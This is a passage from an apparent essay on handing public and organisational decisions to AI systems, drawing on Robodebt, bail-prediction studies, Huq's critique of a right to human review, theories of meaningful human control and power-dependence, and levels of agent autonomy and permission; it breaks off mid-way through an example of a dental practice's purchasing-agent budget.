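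One correction to a shared system can fix every future case, whereas retraining thousands of officials takes years. An organisation could also keep some independence between decisions by using several systems. The argument for independence applies less directly to welfare, because a claimant usually can't try a second agency. In welfare, the danger is that one error harms many people before anyone corrects it.

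### Self-government and the power of the builder

Some people would keep certain decisions with humans even if machines made them well. They think citizens should make and revise the rules they live under, and would lose the ability to do so if they handed those choices to systems they can't understand or challenge.

The Declaration's first principle is that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems." It also says that major changes to work and civic life need democratic support, and that AI must not irreversibly limit people's control over their future. In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, the ethicist Brian Patrick Green makes the more personal argument that people who delegate every means of getting things done will choose only their goals. He calls them "enslaved masters", because they could give orders but achieve nothing alone.

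Delegating a decision can be an act of self-government. A parliament that adopts a benefit formula has chosen it and can later repeal it. Green's comparison with slavery seems too strong when people understand the delegation and can reverse it.

Robodebt shows, though, that formal approval can mean little. A Cabinet committee approved the measure, but the Royal Commission found that the proposal ministers received disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal problem. They had the authority to decide without the information they needed to decide well. On a narrow reading, the scheme met the Declaration's first principle because humans chose to delegate, although the people who received the debt notices did not make that choice.

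The builder of a system also gains power over the people it judges. The builder chooses what to predict, which data to count and where to set the cutoff score, and those choices apply to people who never see them. Leaving decisions with many officials spreads that power out. It also limits how much an authority can do, because officials take time and may object. Robodebt's planners expected to pursue more than 850,000 cases of possible overpayment, far more than officers could have reviewed by hand at the old rate.

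Officials can abuse power too, and a prejudiced official may be harder to detect than a prejudiced formula that outsiders can test. The argument for keeping a decision with a person is therefore strongest when the builder keeps the system secret or people have no alternative to it. Disclosure, competition and public ownership could reduce the builder's power without putting a person in charge of every case.

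### The record of statistical rules

The main argument for handing a decision over is that when two methods do the same job and are otherwise equal, people should use the one that makes fewer errors. Statistical rules often make fewer errors than experts do, so in those cases people should use the rules.

In his 1954 book, Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical methods. The statistical methods did about as well or better in all but one. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. The two were often about equal, but depending on the analysis, statistical methods were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in only 6% to 16%.

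Consistency is a likely reason for the formulas' advantage. A formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, while an expert may weigh it differently when tired or after a vivid recent case. In the studies that Grove and colleagues examined, experience didn't remove the gap, and experts did worse relative to formulas when they had information from interviews.

These studies concern predictions that researchers could later check, such as whether a patient relapsed. They don't show that a formula can determine what someone deserves. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the common argument that machines must be an improvement because human decisions are so flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that this comparison leaves out. That is a good objection to automating a parole decision based on a prediction,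 but a weak objection to using a formula to make the prediction.

### What better bail predictions could do

Bail is a useful test because much of the decision to release or jail a defendant before trial is a prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City cases and simulated the results of using its risk rankings to decide whom to release. Using the rankings could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" in these figures means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider, but the simulations also showed reductions in violent crime.

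Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so such claims are hard to test. One of the researchers' checks relied on the fact that some judges release more people than others, although they see similar cases. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm pick the riskiest for jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The remaining defendants had all actually been released, so the researchers could compare their outcomes with those of the people stricter judges released.

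The gains come from a simulation, and in practice a judge might ignore the algorithm or have good reasons to disagree with it. Judges may care about things the researchers didn't measure, such as a defendant's job or children. The tool's errors can also fall unevenly across racial groups. A false alarm is a person the tool flags as dangerous who would have caused no trouble. Researchers can count false alarms as a share of everyone the tool flags, or of everyone who would have caused no trouble. If two racial groups have different rates of reoffending, an imperfect tool generally can't make both shares equal across the groups. Huq points out that returning to human judges doesn't solve this, since their errors can fall unevenly too.

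### Judges who differ, and decisions that come late

People in the same situation should get the same treatment. A rule would treat them alike, but human decision-makers differ in ways unrelated to the case. American sentencing gives some evidence of how large these differences can be. Federal judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple formula until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled, according to studies that Huq cites. In one study, a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer.

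But consistency is valuable only if the rule is good. Robodebt applied the same averaging to everyone, and more variation would have saved some people from a false debt. Huq accepts that differences alone don't prove a sentencing system is flawed, because judging which differences are unjustified requires a view of why the state punishes. But he doubts that the differences grew because judges were fitting sentences more closely to each offender.

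Delay is a separate reason to automate a decision. A careful decision can be useless if it arrives after the claimant has lost her home. If there aren't enough trained staff, the alternative to software may be no decision at all, in which case comparing the software's decision with an ideal human one would be misleading.

Delays are a stronger reason to automate some steps than others. Gathering a veteran's records faster helps him whatever the result, and an automatic grant gets him paid sooner. An automatic refusal is also fast, but it leaves the claimant to get any errors corrected. A backlog isn't always a reason to prefer software to hiring, because governments can create the staff shortage themselves.

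### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Many people who want decisions made by a person want this to be a legal right. *The right to human decision* reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed such a right, generally as a right to have a person with final authority review an important automated decision.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that a general right to a human decision is not justified. He limits his argument to decisions that a government makes about large numbers of individuals, such as decisions on welfare and bail. People choose a machine-learning system's data and goal, he reasons, so every decision it makes already involves people. The right therefore means something only if it guarantees human judgement after the system has classified a particular person.

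He argues that accuracy can't justify that guarantee, because machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective tool for finding defective water pipes, and the human method that replaced it found far fewer of them.

He also does not think that dignity clearly favours people. A hurried official may humiliate a claimant or dislike her. Some users of Woebot, an automated therapy program, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. The wish for a human listener may be a taste that later generations won't share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on Huq's article, likewise suggests that the public may one day call for AI to make government decisions.

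Cases like Catherine Taylor's are harder for Huq because a person corrected her result, which suggests that a right to human review would help. He replies that people the system had correctly refused would appeal too. He calls them "Elizabeth Taylors" and doubts that reviewers can reliably tell them from people like Catherine. He also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk predictions made them less accurate.

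Suppose, for example, that a system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and all the claimants appeal. The reviewer corrects 80% of the wrongful refusals but also grants 10% of the claims that the system was right to refuse. She fixes 40 errors and makes 95 new ones, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 105.

Whether that is worse depends on how much harm each error does, as well as on the number of errors. Huq is right that wrongful grants do harm, since the money could have gone to someone in need. But if a wrongful refusal makes a family lose its home and a wrongful grant costs the state a modest sum, fixing 40 refusals could easily be worth 95 mistaken grants.

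Huq next considers the complaint that machines give no reasons and judge people as members of groups. He replies that governments do many things without giving reasons, and that a system's designers have already built their reasons into it. He accepts a narrower version of the complaint about groups, and illustrates it with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, can guess that the screen is blue, but a friend who walks past can see that it is. Only the friend's belief would change if the colour did. Punishing people on evidence like the owner's doesn't deter them, because their own conduct makes no difference to the result. He thinks this matters when the state assigns blame for a past act, but not when it makes a prediction.

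Finally, he considers wider effects, including the power that data gives large organisations and the danger that officials will trust machines too much. He takes these seriously but doubts that individuals acting separately could fix them by using a personal right. He prefers audits, better training data and direct limits on concentrated power.

Huq still thinks governments should not use machines where there is too little data, where there is no good measure of what they want to predict, or where the decision has an ethical component. That last limit is close to Weizenbaum's, though Huq bases it on what machine learning can do. Elsewhere he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a system that does not rely on flawed data, performs to the industry's usual standard, and respects due process, privacy and equality.

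Robodebt used a fixed rule rather than machine learning, but it is a good test of this proposal. Its averaging would clearly have failed Huq's standard, but an audit might have missed it. The Ombudsman investigated the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it was operating within the law, but an official had misled him during the investigation. An audit depends on the honesty of the people it examines, and individual complaints can reveal errors that officials would like to hide. Huq allows that reviewing individual cases may help to diagnose wider faults, which seems a stronger reason for keeping such review than he suggests. He also admits that he has no complete answer to the view that a state's legitimacy depends on letting people take part in decisions about them.

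### Which reasons depend on accuracy

Some reasons for keeping a decision with a person are based on the prediction that the machine will make mistakes. Better software would weaken those reasons, but others would apply even if the machine never made a mistake.

| Reason to keep a person | If the machine becomes more accurate |
|---|---|
| A person can spot unusual cases | Disappears, if the machine is also better at those cases |
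| The affected person may know missing facts | Shrinks as the system's information improves |
| One system repeats its error everywhere | Shrinks, but can outlast a gain in average accuracy |
| Someone must be answerable | Remains |
| The affected person deserves a hearing and reasons | Remains |
| People should govern themselves | Remains |
| The builder gains power over those it judges | Remains, and may grow as more organisations adopt the system |

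A system can become more accurate on average while getting worse in unusual cases, such as rare illnesses, because these cases barely affect the average. An agency that reports only an overall error rate therefore hasn't shown that it no longer needs a person.

Not all of the remaining reasons require a person in every case. A minister can be accountable for a system, and a legislature can govern by choosing the system's rules. The claim to a hearing comes closest to requiring a person for each applicant, but even that may require only someone who listens and has the power to change the result.

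The reasons for handing a decision to an AI system depend on how accurate the system is. Better predictions strengthen the argument that handing the decision over will produce better results. A bad system can also be fast and consistent, so speed and consistency count in a system's favour only once it is accurate enough to trust.

Some decisions can be judged only partly by their accuracy. A parole board can later check whether a prisoner reoffended, and a formula may well predict that better than the board does. But the board also has to decide whether he has served long enough for what he did. No later event will show whether it was right about that, so there is no error rate by which to compare the board with a machine.

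## How control differs from dependence

The reasons for keeping a decision with a person all hold only if that person can do something about the result. A reviewer who handles unusual cases needs a way to change the outcome, and a minister who answers for a system needs a way to stop it. The formal right to decide doesn't guarantee either. The reviewer may not be able to see that anything is wrong, which is a problem of control. The minister may see the fault but be unable to stop the system because her department can no longer do the work any other way, which is a problem of dependence.

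### What control requires

The manager of an office that uses software to decide benefit claims may hear that it could be refusing people who qualify. Her control over the software depends on what she knows about it, whether she can judge its work, and whether she has the authority, means and time to change or stop it. It also depends on whether she can cope with the consequences of doing so.

It is often harder to know what an AI system is doing than what other tools are doing. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that someone who picks up a damaged shovel can see or feel the damage. Radiologists can tell when a patient isn't holding his breath during an MRI scan, and they pause it because the image would be inaccurate. Most AI systems give no comparable warning, so a wrong refusal can look like a right one. A confidence score may not help, because small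 changes to an input can make a system give a badly wrong answer with high confidence. The manager may know that the system is right 95% of the time without knowing which claims it gets wrong.

She also needs the competence to judge what she sees. A full account of why the system refused a claim is little use to someone who couldn't decide the claim herself. Buijsman and colleagues count a person's sense of her own certainty as part of this competence. People need to feel doubt when there is reason for it. Without signs of failure, they may confidently accept bad recommendations or reject good ones. Competence can also fade as people stop doing the work themselves.

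The authority to stop an AI system and the means to do it can belong to different people. A manager may have the right to suspend the system while only the supplier's engineers, who may not have that right, know how. Control also depends on what changes the manager can make. If she can only turn the whole system on or off, she will probably tolerate many faults that she would have corrected if she could change a single rule.

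She also has to be able to act in time. If refusal letters go out every night and a warning takes two days to investigate, two nights' letters will have been sent before she can act on it.

The remaining condition is that she can withstand the consequences of acting, which could include a backlog, a penalty under the supplier's contract or damage to her career. Definitions of control often leave this out. In its declaration, the Future of Life Institute describes meaningful human control as the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems", and separately asks that operators be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. A system would arguably meet both requirements if its off switch worked but the consequences of using it were too severe for anyone to accept. The declaration also says that AI should not "enfeeble" its users, but it lists this under personal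 liberty rather than human control.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control but had no detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough, since a person whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on has too little information and too few options to control anything.

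Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia may not meet the first requirement. Someone afraid to leave the house, for example, may see that a stranger outside needs help and still be unable to go. A brainwashed person does not meet the second, because the process may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and they turn the two requirements into two necessary conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

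Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would have done if the reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies well. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a claims system might learn to refuse people whose doctors write short letters. It could be right about most of them, but it would refuse them even if they were gravely ill.

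Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. One of the paper's examples fails this condition because no single person understands both. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A benefits office and its software supplier could easily end up in the same position.

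The responsible person doesn't have to be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. The paper applies the same reasoning to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, he should check, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he may have to do. If he skips this check and the system then stops him from doing what he has to do, he can be responsible for the collision. He also relies on engineers and inspectors, and the responsibility may trace back to them if they failed to do their part. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

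Unlike the manager's list of conditions, this account doesn't require anyone to be able to step in at the last moment. A designer could keep an automated car under control by giving it a separate lane, so that it never meets a cyclist. The account also requires more than the ability to intervene, since the manager might be able to stop a system at any time even if its decisions don't track anything relevant. Control doesn't guarantee good results on either account. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, which is why he is to blame.

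The tracking and tracing conditions don't cover how hard it would be to stop using a system. A manager could understand her office's system, accept responsibility for it and see it respond correctly to the office's reasons, and still be unable to do without it. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the two conditions are meant to be necessary, not a complete list. But someone who assessed the office by these conditions alone could miss how much it depends on the system.

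### Dependence as the other side's power

In his influential *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) treated power as a feature of a relationship, based on how much each side depends on the other. He objected to calling people "powerful" as if power were a personal trait, since someone can dominate one person and be subservient to another.

In his account, A's dependence on B rises with how much A has invested in goals that B helps A reach, and falls as those goals become easier to reach elsewhere, taking into account the cost of the alternatives. A home builder who badly wants to build and can borrow from only one lender depends heavily on that lender. A second lender would make the builder less dependent, but not by much if its loans were ruinously expensive.

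Emerson then defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. The relationship has two equations because dependence usually runs both ways:

- power of A over B = dependence of B on A
- power of B over A = dependence of A on B

A's power advantage over B is B's dependence on A minus A's dependence on B. If both depend on each other heavily and equally, neither has an advantage, but each has a lot of power over the other. Emerson did not specify exactly how investment and alternatives combine to determine dependence, so nobody can put numbers into the equations without first deciding how to measure these two factors.

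Power in this sense can exist without anyone using it. It becomes visible only when one side demands something the other doesn't want to give. For example, a software supplier that has never raised its price may still be able to double it, and the office using the software would find this out only when the price went up.

The balance can also shift without either side changing its behaviour towards the other. Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The befriended child now has an alternative and slowly comes to dominate the other, who wants company as much as before. Similarly, a supplier with one customer needs that customer badly. Once it has 200 customers, it can do without any one of them, even though the first customer's contract hasn't changed.

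Emerson's theory needs some adjustment for software because its actors are people or groups, and a program that sorts claims makes no demands. The office's dependence gives power to whoever can withdraw or alter the program, such as the supplier or the two employees who know how to maintain it. If the office owns its system and many of its staff can repair it, nobody may gain much power over the office, but it still depends on the system because a breakdown would stop the work.

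According to Emerson, an unbalanced relationship can become more equal in four ways. The weaker side can care less about what it gets from the stronger side, or find other ways to get it. The stronger side can value the relationship more, or lose its own alternatives, for example when workers who used to bargain separately form a union.

He distinguished these changes from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values so that the other's demands hurt less. If the supplier stopped providing reasons, an office that used to insist on seeing the reason for every refusal might decide that it never needed them. The staff would feel better about the arrangement, but the supplier would have as much power as before.

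### Four combinations

Control and dependence can each be high or low, and knowing one doesn't reveal the other. These four invented cases show all the combinations.

| Who | Control over the system | Loss if the system disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller whose AI assistant shows her each booking before paying | High: she can refuse, change or cancel it | Low: she can book the trip herself in half an hour |
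| A port that owns its ship-scheduling program and employs engineers who understand it | High: they can correct a schedule within minutes | High: the planners could not schedule the ships by hand |
| A shop that finds most of its customers through an online marketplace's ranking system | Low: it cannot inspect or change the ranking | High: most of its sales would go |
| A job applicant ranked by an employer's software | Low: she may not know that it exists | Low: the employer would simply assess her another way |

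The port shows why heavy dependence doesn't automatically remove control. Switching the program off would be very expensive, but the engineers can correct it while it keeps running. They would have less control if fixing a fault meant shutting the program down for a month. Dependence mainly weakens people's power to stop a system, and may leave their power to adjust it almost intact.

The job applicant is the easiest to overlook. She doesn't depend on the software and might be better off without it, yet it can keep her from getting the job. Low dependence therefore doesn't protect people whom a system judges on someone else's behalf.

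The cases also call for different changes. A second marketplace would make the shop less dependent without giving it any say over the first one's ranking. A right to challenge the ranking would give the shop some control, but it would still lose most of its sales if the marketplace closed. The job applicant needs rights against the employer, and neither an alternative supplier nor a spare copy of the software would help.

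### An office that can no longer switch off its system

Dependence can grow while everyone's formal powers stay the same. Suppose the benefits office receives 500 claims a day and has 20 caseworkers who can each decide 25, so every claim can be decided on the day it arrives. The office then introduces a system that decides all 500, and over the next few years it cuts its staff to four.

On the system's first day, the manager could switch it off and give the claims back to the caseworkers. After the staff cuts, she has the same authority and the switch still works. But the four remaining caseworkers can handle only 100 claims a day, so switching the system off would leave 400 claims undone each day. After 30 working days, the backlog would be 12,000.

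A claim that arrived at that point would have 12,000 others ahead of it. Four caseworkers would need 120 working days, or nearly six months, to reach it. If the manager hired 16 people who could work at full speed immediately, the office would again process 500 claims a day. That would stop the backlog from growing but not reduce it.

The staff cuts also raise how serious a fault must be before switching off makes sense. Suppose the system gets 25 claims a day wrong that caseworkers would have got right. With all 20 caseworkers, switching off would prevent those errors without delaying any claims. With only four, it would also delay 400 claims. On that day's figures alone, the manager should switch off only if a wrong decision does more than 16 times as much harm as a delayed one. As the queue grows, the delays get longer and each does more harm, which further weakens the case for switching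 off.

In Emerson's terms, the office still wants to decide 500 claims a day, but its alternatives have shrunk from 20 caseworkers to four. If an outside company supplies the system, that company now has more power over the office and could probably get it to accept a higher price or a worse contract that the manager would once have refused.

The manager has kept more of her other powers. She may still be able to correct a rule the same afternoon. She could also tell the system to grant claims but send any it would refuse to a caseworker. If there were no more than 100 of these a day, four people could decide them all. This would help with wrongful refusals but not with wrongful payments.

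But the manager may know less about the system than she used to. If checking a claim takes as long as deciding one, four caseworkers can check at most a fifth of the day's claims, and only if they do nothing else. She is therefore more likely to miss a fault, as well as being less able to respond to it in the most drastic way.

Even her authority may be less secure than it looks. Emerson describes authority as power that a group supports within certain limits. In his example, a university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the faculty backs that demand, but they would side with the lecturer if the dean told him to polish the dean's car. The claims manager clearly has the right to switch the system off, but her superiors might stop supporting her if 2,000 people were waiting at the end of the first week.

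The manager may be right to keep a faulty system running because the alternative is worse, but she has less control than she had before the staff left because her options are worse. If Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's pilot skipped the check that would have warned him he could be locked in, his responsibility traces back to that omission. Similarly, responsibility for the harm done by the claims system could trace back to whoever cut the staff without asking what would happen if the office had to stop using it. That person may have had good reasons, since the cuts saved 16 salaries, but the budget didn't show how much harder it would become to stop using the system.

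### The master who comes to depend on the machine

The philosopher Coeckelbergh argues in *The tragedy of the master* (2015) that people remain the masters, but automation threatens to make them vulnerable, alienated and automated themselves. Coeckelbergh sees this as the main problem, rather than the machine takeover that people who worry about automation often imagine.

The argument uses Hegel's story of the master and the slave. The master gives orders and lives off the work of the slave, who develops the tools and learns how to use them. The master becomes less and less able to manage alone but keeps his title, just as the claims manager keeps her authority. Coeckelbergh notes that a master who only supervises a machine isn't really working in the relevant sense, whereas one who repairs it is less distant from it and needs practical knowledge. By that measure, the port's engineers are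 in a better position than the claims manager, although both organisations depend on their software.

In *Hacking Technological Practices and the Vulnerability of the Modern Hero* (2015), a reply to two commentators, Coeckelbergh adds that the dependence may really be on other people. Users who know little about technology come to rely on the programmers who were meant to serve them. This is close to what Emerson's theory implies about software. It also makes the story more useful, because the supplier of the claims system, unlike the system itself, has interests and may well want a better contract.

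Coeckelbergh also has doubts about the comparison because it can make growing dependence look inevitable, when people can shape the technologies they use and use them in ways the designers didn't intend. It also suggests that people and technology start out separate and only later become entangled. He thinks people have always made and used tools, so there was never a master who could do without them.

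The second doubt seems right, but the arrangements still differ. When the office had 20 caseworkers, it already depended on computers, telephones and electricity, but it could still have switched off the system that decided its claims.

### The objection that everyone depends on something

People have always relied on tools and on each other, so it may seem strange to treat dependence as a problem. Patients depend on doctors, and households depend on power grids. Prunkl argued that dependence alone can't defeat autonomy. She drew on relational accounts of autonomy, which hold that people develop and use their ability to govern themselves through relationships with others.

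A disabled woman may rely on a carer to help her dress and travel. Without the carer, she would depend on nobody but would be far less able to live as she chooses. The arrangement would threaten her autonomy if the carer started deciding when she could go out, and she had no one to complain to and no other carer to call. On a relational account of autonomy, how the relationship works therefore matters far more than her need for help.

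Some dependence on AI seems harmless for similar reasons. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a programmer who gradually loses some of her ability to code alone but writes better code with an AI assistant. This may be a good exchange because it leaves her better able to reach her larger goals. They worry much more about people losing the ability to make decisions or to control their own values. The distinction is sensible, though a person may not notice when she moves from the first kind of dependence to the second. A programmer who lets the assistant write a function may later let it decide what the program should do.

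The objection therefore refutes the claim that all dependence is bad, but it doesn't show that all dependence is acceptable. Philip Pettit's work on domination helps to distinguish the acceptable cases from the others. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which political liberty means independence from arbitrary power, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, a person can be unfree even if nobody is interfering with her.

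The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may let the slave do almost anything, but he could change his mind tomorrow. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) explains that Roman thinkers regarded the slave as unfree however much latitude the master gave, because the law didn't protect his choices regardless of what others wanted. Freedom in this sense comes in degrees, and any domination reduces it. Pettit was replying to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who has questioned whether this idea of freedom should be so central in deciding what the state ought to do for its citizens.

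For AI, this suggests asking whether a provider is accountable, meaning that someone can make it respect the interests of the people who rely on it, and whether those people can replace it without undue hardship. A provider that is neither accountable nor replaceable in this way may have dominating power over its customers, even if it has so far always chosen to treat them well.

Patients usually have both alternatives and accountability. They can seek a second opinion, and a licensing body can stop a dangerous doctor from practising. A household often can't replace its power grid, but a regulator may limit the price and require the company to keep supplying it. Strong accountability can partly make up for a lack of alternatives. An office has neither protection if its AI supplier can change the system or end the service at short notice and finding another supplier would take a year. The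 office's claimants are even worse off, because they rely on the same supplier and have no contract with it.

Having several providers to choose from may not be enough. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists can dominate workers who are free to leave any particular firm, and even workers whose basic income would let them leave employment altogether. On this view, power dominates to the extent that nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests of the people subject to it. Likewise, an office could be free to switch between five suppliers but still be unable to inspect how the system decides claims, because none of them allows it.

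The comparison with slavery and employment also has limits. Pettit is concerned with people's freedom, and a bank that pays too much for software because it can't switch suppliers has a commercial problem more than a moral one. The argument is much stronger when a person's income or medical care depends on the system.

Accountability protects people only against a provider's misuse of its power. A storm can still bring down a well-regulated electricity company's lines, which is why hospitals keep generators.

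## How much an AI agent may do without asking

Someone who delegates a task to an AI agent can decide in advance which steps it may take alone and when it must stop and ask her. Correcting the agent afterwards may be too late, because it can send fifty emails in the time she needs to read one. But limits help only if something enforces them and she pays attention when the agent asks.

### Ten levels and five roles

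*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated underwater vehicles, describes ten levels of machine autonomy. At level 1, a person does all the deciding. The computer lists options at level 2, recommends one at level 3, and selects one at level 4, but the person still chooses whether to act on it. At level 5, the computer acts if the person approves (the person is "in the loop"), and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time (the person is "on the loop"). From level 7, the computer does the whole job. It always tells the person what it did at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only if it judges this necessary at level 9. At level 10, the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

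This scale works well for a single action. But an AI agent may take hundreds of different actions in one task, so it can be more useful to ask what part the user plays in the whole task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It applies all five to the same request, for help finding out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, its tools and the computer stay the same at every level.

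At level 1, the user is an operator. She plans the research herself and calls on the agent when she wants help. It might suggest search terms when she opens a browser, summarise a report when she clicks a button, or complete lines of code while she analyses a dataset. It carries out its suggestions only after she accepts them. Feng and colleagues think this suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and people learning a skill.

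At level 2, she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it directly, and they divide the work. She might give the agent the reading and keep the hypotheses and data analysis for herself. If it starts inventing references, she can take over its share.

At level 3 she is a consultant, and may no longer be able to take over from the agent. The agent plans and works for long stretches, and asks her questions such as which literature deserves a closer look. She can pause it, comment on its findings and have it redo a step. But she can't delete the statistics from the plan herself, and has to ask the agent to do it.

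At level 4, the user is an approver. Before the work starts, she can list the actions that need her approval. Then the agent contacts her only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. It shows her its plan but doesn't ask for comments, and it chooses the datasets itself. A level 3 agent might ask what she wants from the final report, whereas a level 4 agent proposes a casual document in bullet points and asks her to confirm.

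At level 5, the user is an observer who can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch, but can't redirect it. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in a sealed test environment, and for material so complex that a user who stepped in would add more errors than she removed.

An approver can have less influence over an agent's work than her title suggests. She can reject the bullet points the agent writes, but it has already chosen the sources and data, which probably affect the conclusions more.

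*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applies these levels to 30 agents already in use. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, because they act and then wait for the next prompt. Browser agents, which operate websites for their users, were at levels 4 and 5. Two of them, Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use, gave the user no way to step in during a task. Only five of the 30 agents offered a "watch mode" for overseeing critical actions as they happened. The same assistant can also operate at different levels, such as level 1 in an ordinary chat and level 3 or higher in its "deep research" function.

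### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues argue that developers should decide how much autonomy to give an agent separately from how capable they make it. They can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let an agent whose only tool is a calculator do sums all day without supervision.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn this idea into a procedure. They work at ExxonMobil, and their framework extends the process by which the company reviews its AI projects. Reviewers give each system one grade for what it can do and another for what it may do. The capability grades run from C1, a model that recognises patterns when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. The grades for permission are:

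- A1: the agent does one limited task each time a person starts it.
- A2: the agent advises, and people carry out every action.
- A3: the agent acts under supervision, and people approve its actions or can reverse or mitigate them.
- A4: people set the goal and the limits, but nobody approves individual steps.
- A5: the agent makes decisions under policies that people wrote beforehand.

A system's capability sets the highest permission it could receive. Reviewers then lower the permission if they judge the risk unacceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

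The paper describes two systems that ExxonMobil keeps one level below what they could do. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do this unsupervised, but the company keeps it at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out some tasks itself but may only advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

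These examples show that a large company can use the distinction, but Zheng and colleagues don't measure whether it prevents errors. They also point out that an organisation can raise or lower an agent's permission without reassessing its capability. This is convenient when staff have good reasons to trust the agent more, but it could also let a manager who is short of staff approve A4 without new evidence.

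Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an independent body states the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. The developer would supply the agent and evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent were given a new tool or used in a new setting. The tests could include a person on standby, who helps a little more in each round until the agent succeeds. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) describe a method that takes fewer resources. They score the code that runs an agent for its possible impact and for human oversight, without running the agent. Feng and colleagues consider this a useful preliminary step, but note that code doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact.

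An agent's certified autonomy level is still a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Feng and colleagues give the example of agents that can earn their own money, an ability some developers treat as a warning sign. An agent that can do this alone is, in practice, about as risky as one that needs a single click of approval.

### What the limit should depend on

Four criteria are useful for deciding how much an agent may do alone: how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, how many people it would affect, and whether those people could contest it.

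Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorises it. A payment is just as hard to recover when a manager has approved it. They classify drafts and pending records as easy to undo, and payments, final submissions and changes to official records as hard to undo. The same software can produce both kinds. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can roll back, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant.

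The number of people affected matters because an agent can repeat a small mistake very quickly. Telling one patient the wrong appointment time is a nuisance, but telling 5,000 patients could close a clinic for a day. The clinic could have its agent send 20 messages, then wait for someone to check them before sending the rest.

People can contest a result only if they know about it and somebody has the power to change it. Suppose an agent screens out a job applicant. The employer could easily reverse this by reading her application, but if she never learns why she heard nothing, she won't ask, and the mistake will probably be permanent. Users can reasonably accept risks to their own money or time, but their approval doesn't protect the applicant.

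### A purchasing agent with a budget

Suppose a dental practice has an agent that buys its supplies. In a normal week it places 40 orders worth $3,840. Of these, 36 are small, averaging $40 each, and four are larger, averaging $600. The practice manager sets these limits:

| Type of order | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Up to $100, from an approved supplier | Place it alone, up to $1,600 a week in total |
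| Over $100 and up to $2,000, or any item that can't be returned | Prepare it and wait for the manager |
| Over $2,000, or from a new supplier | Nothing: the manager orders it herself |

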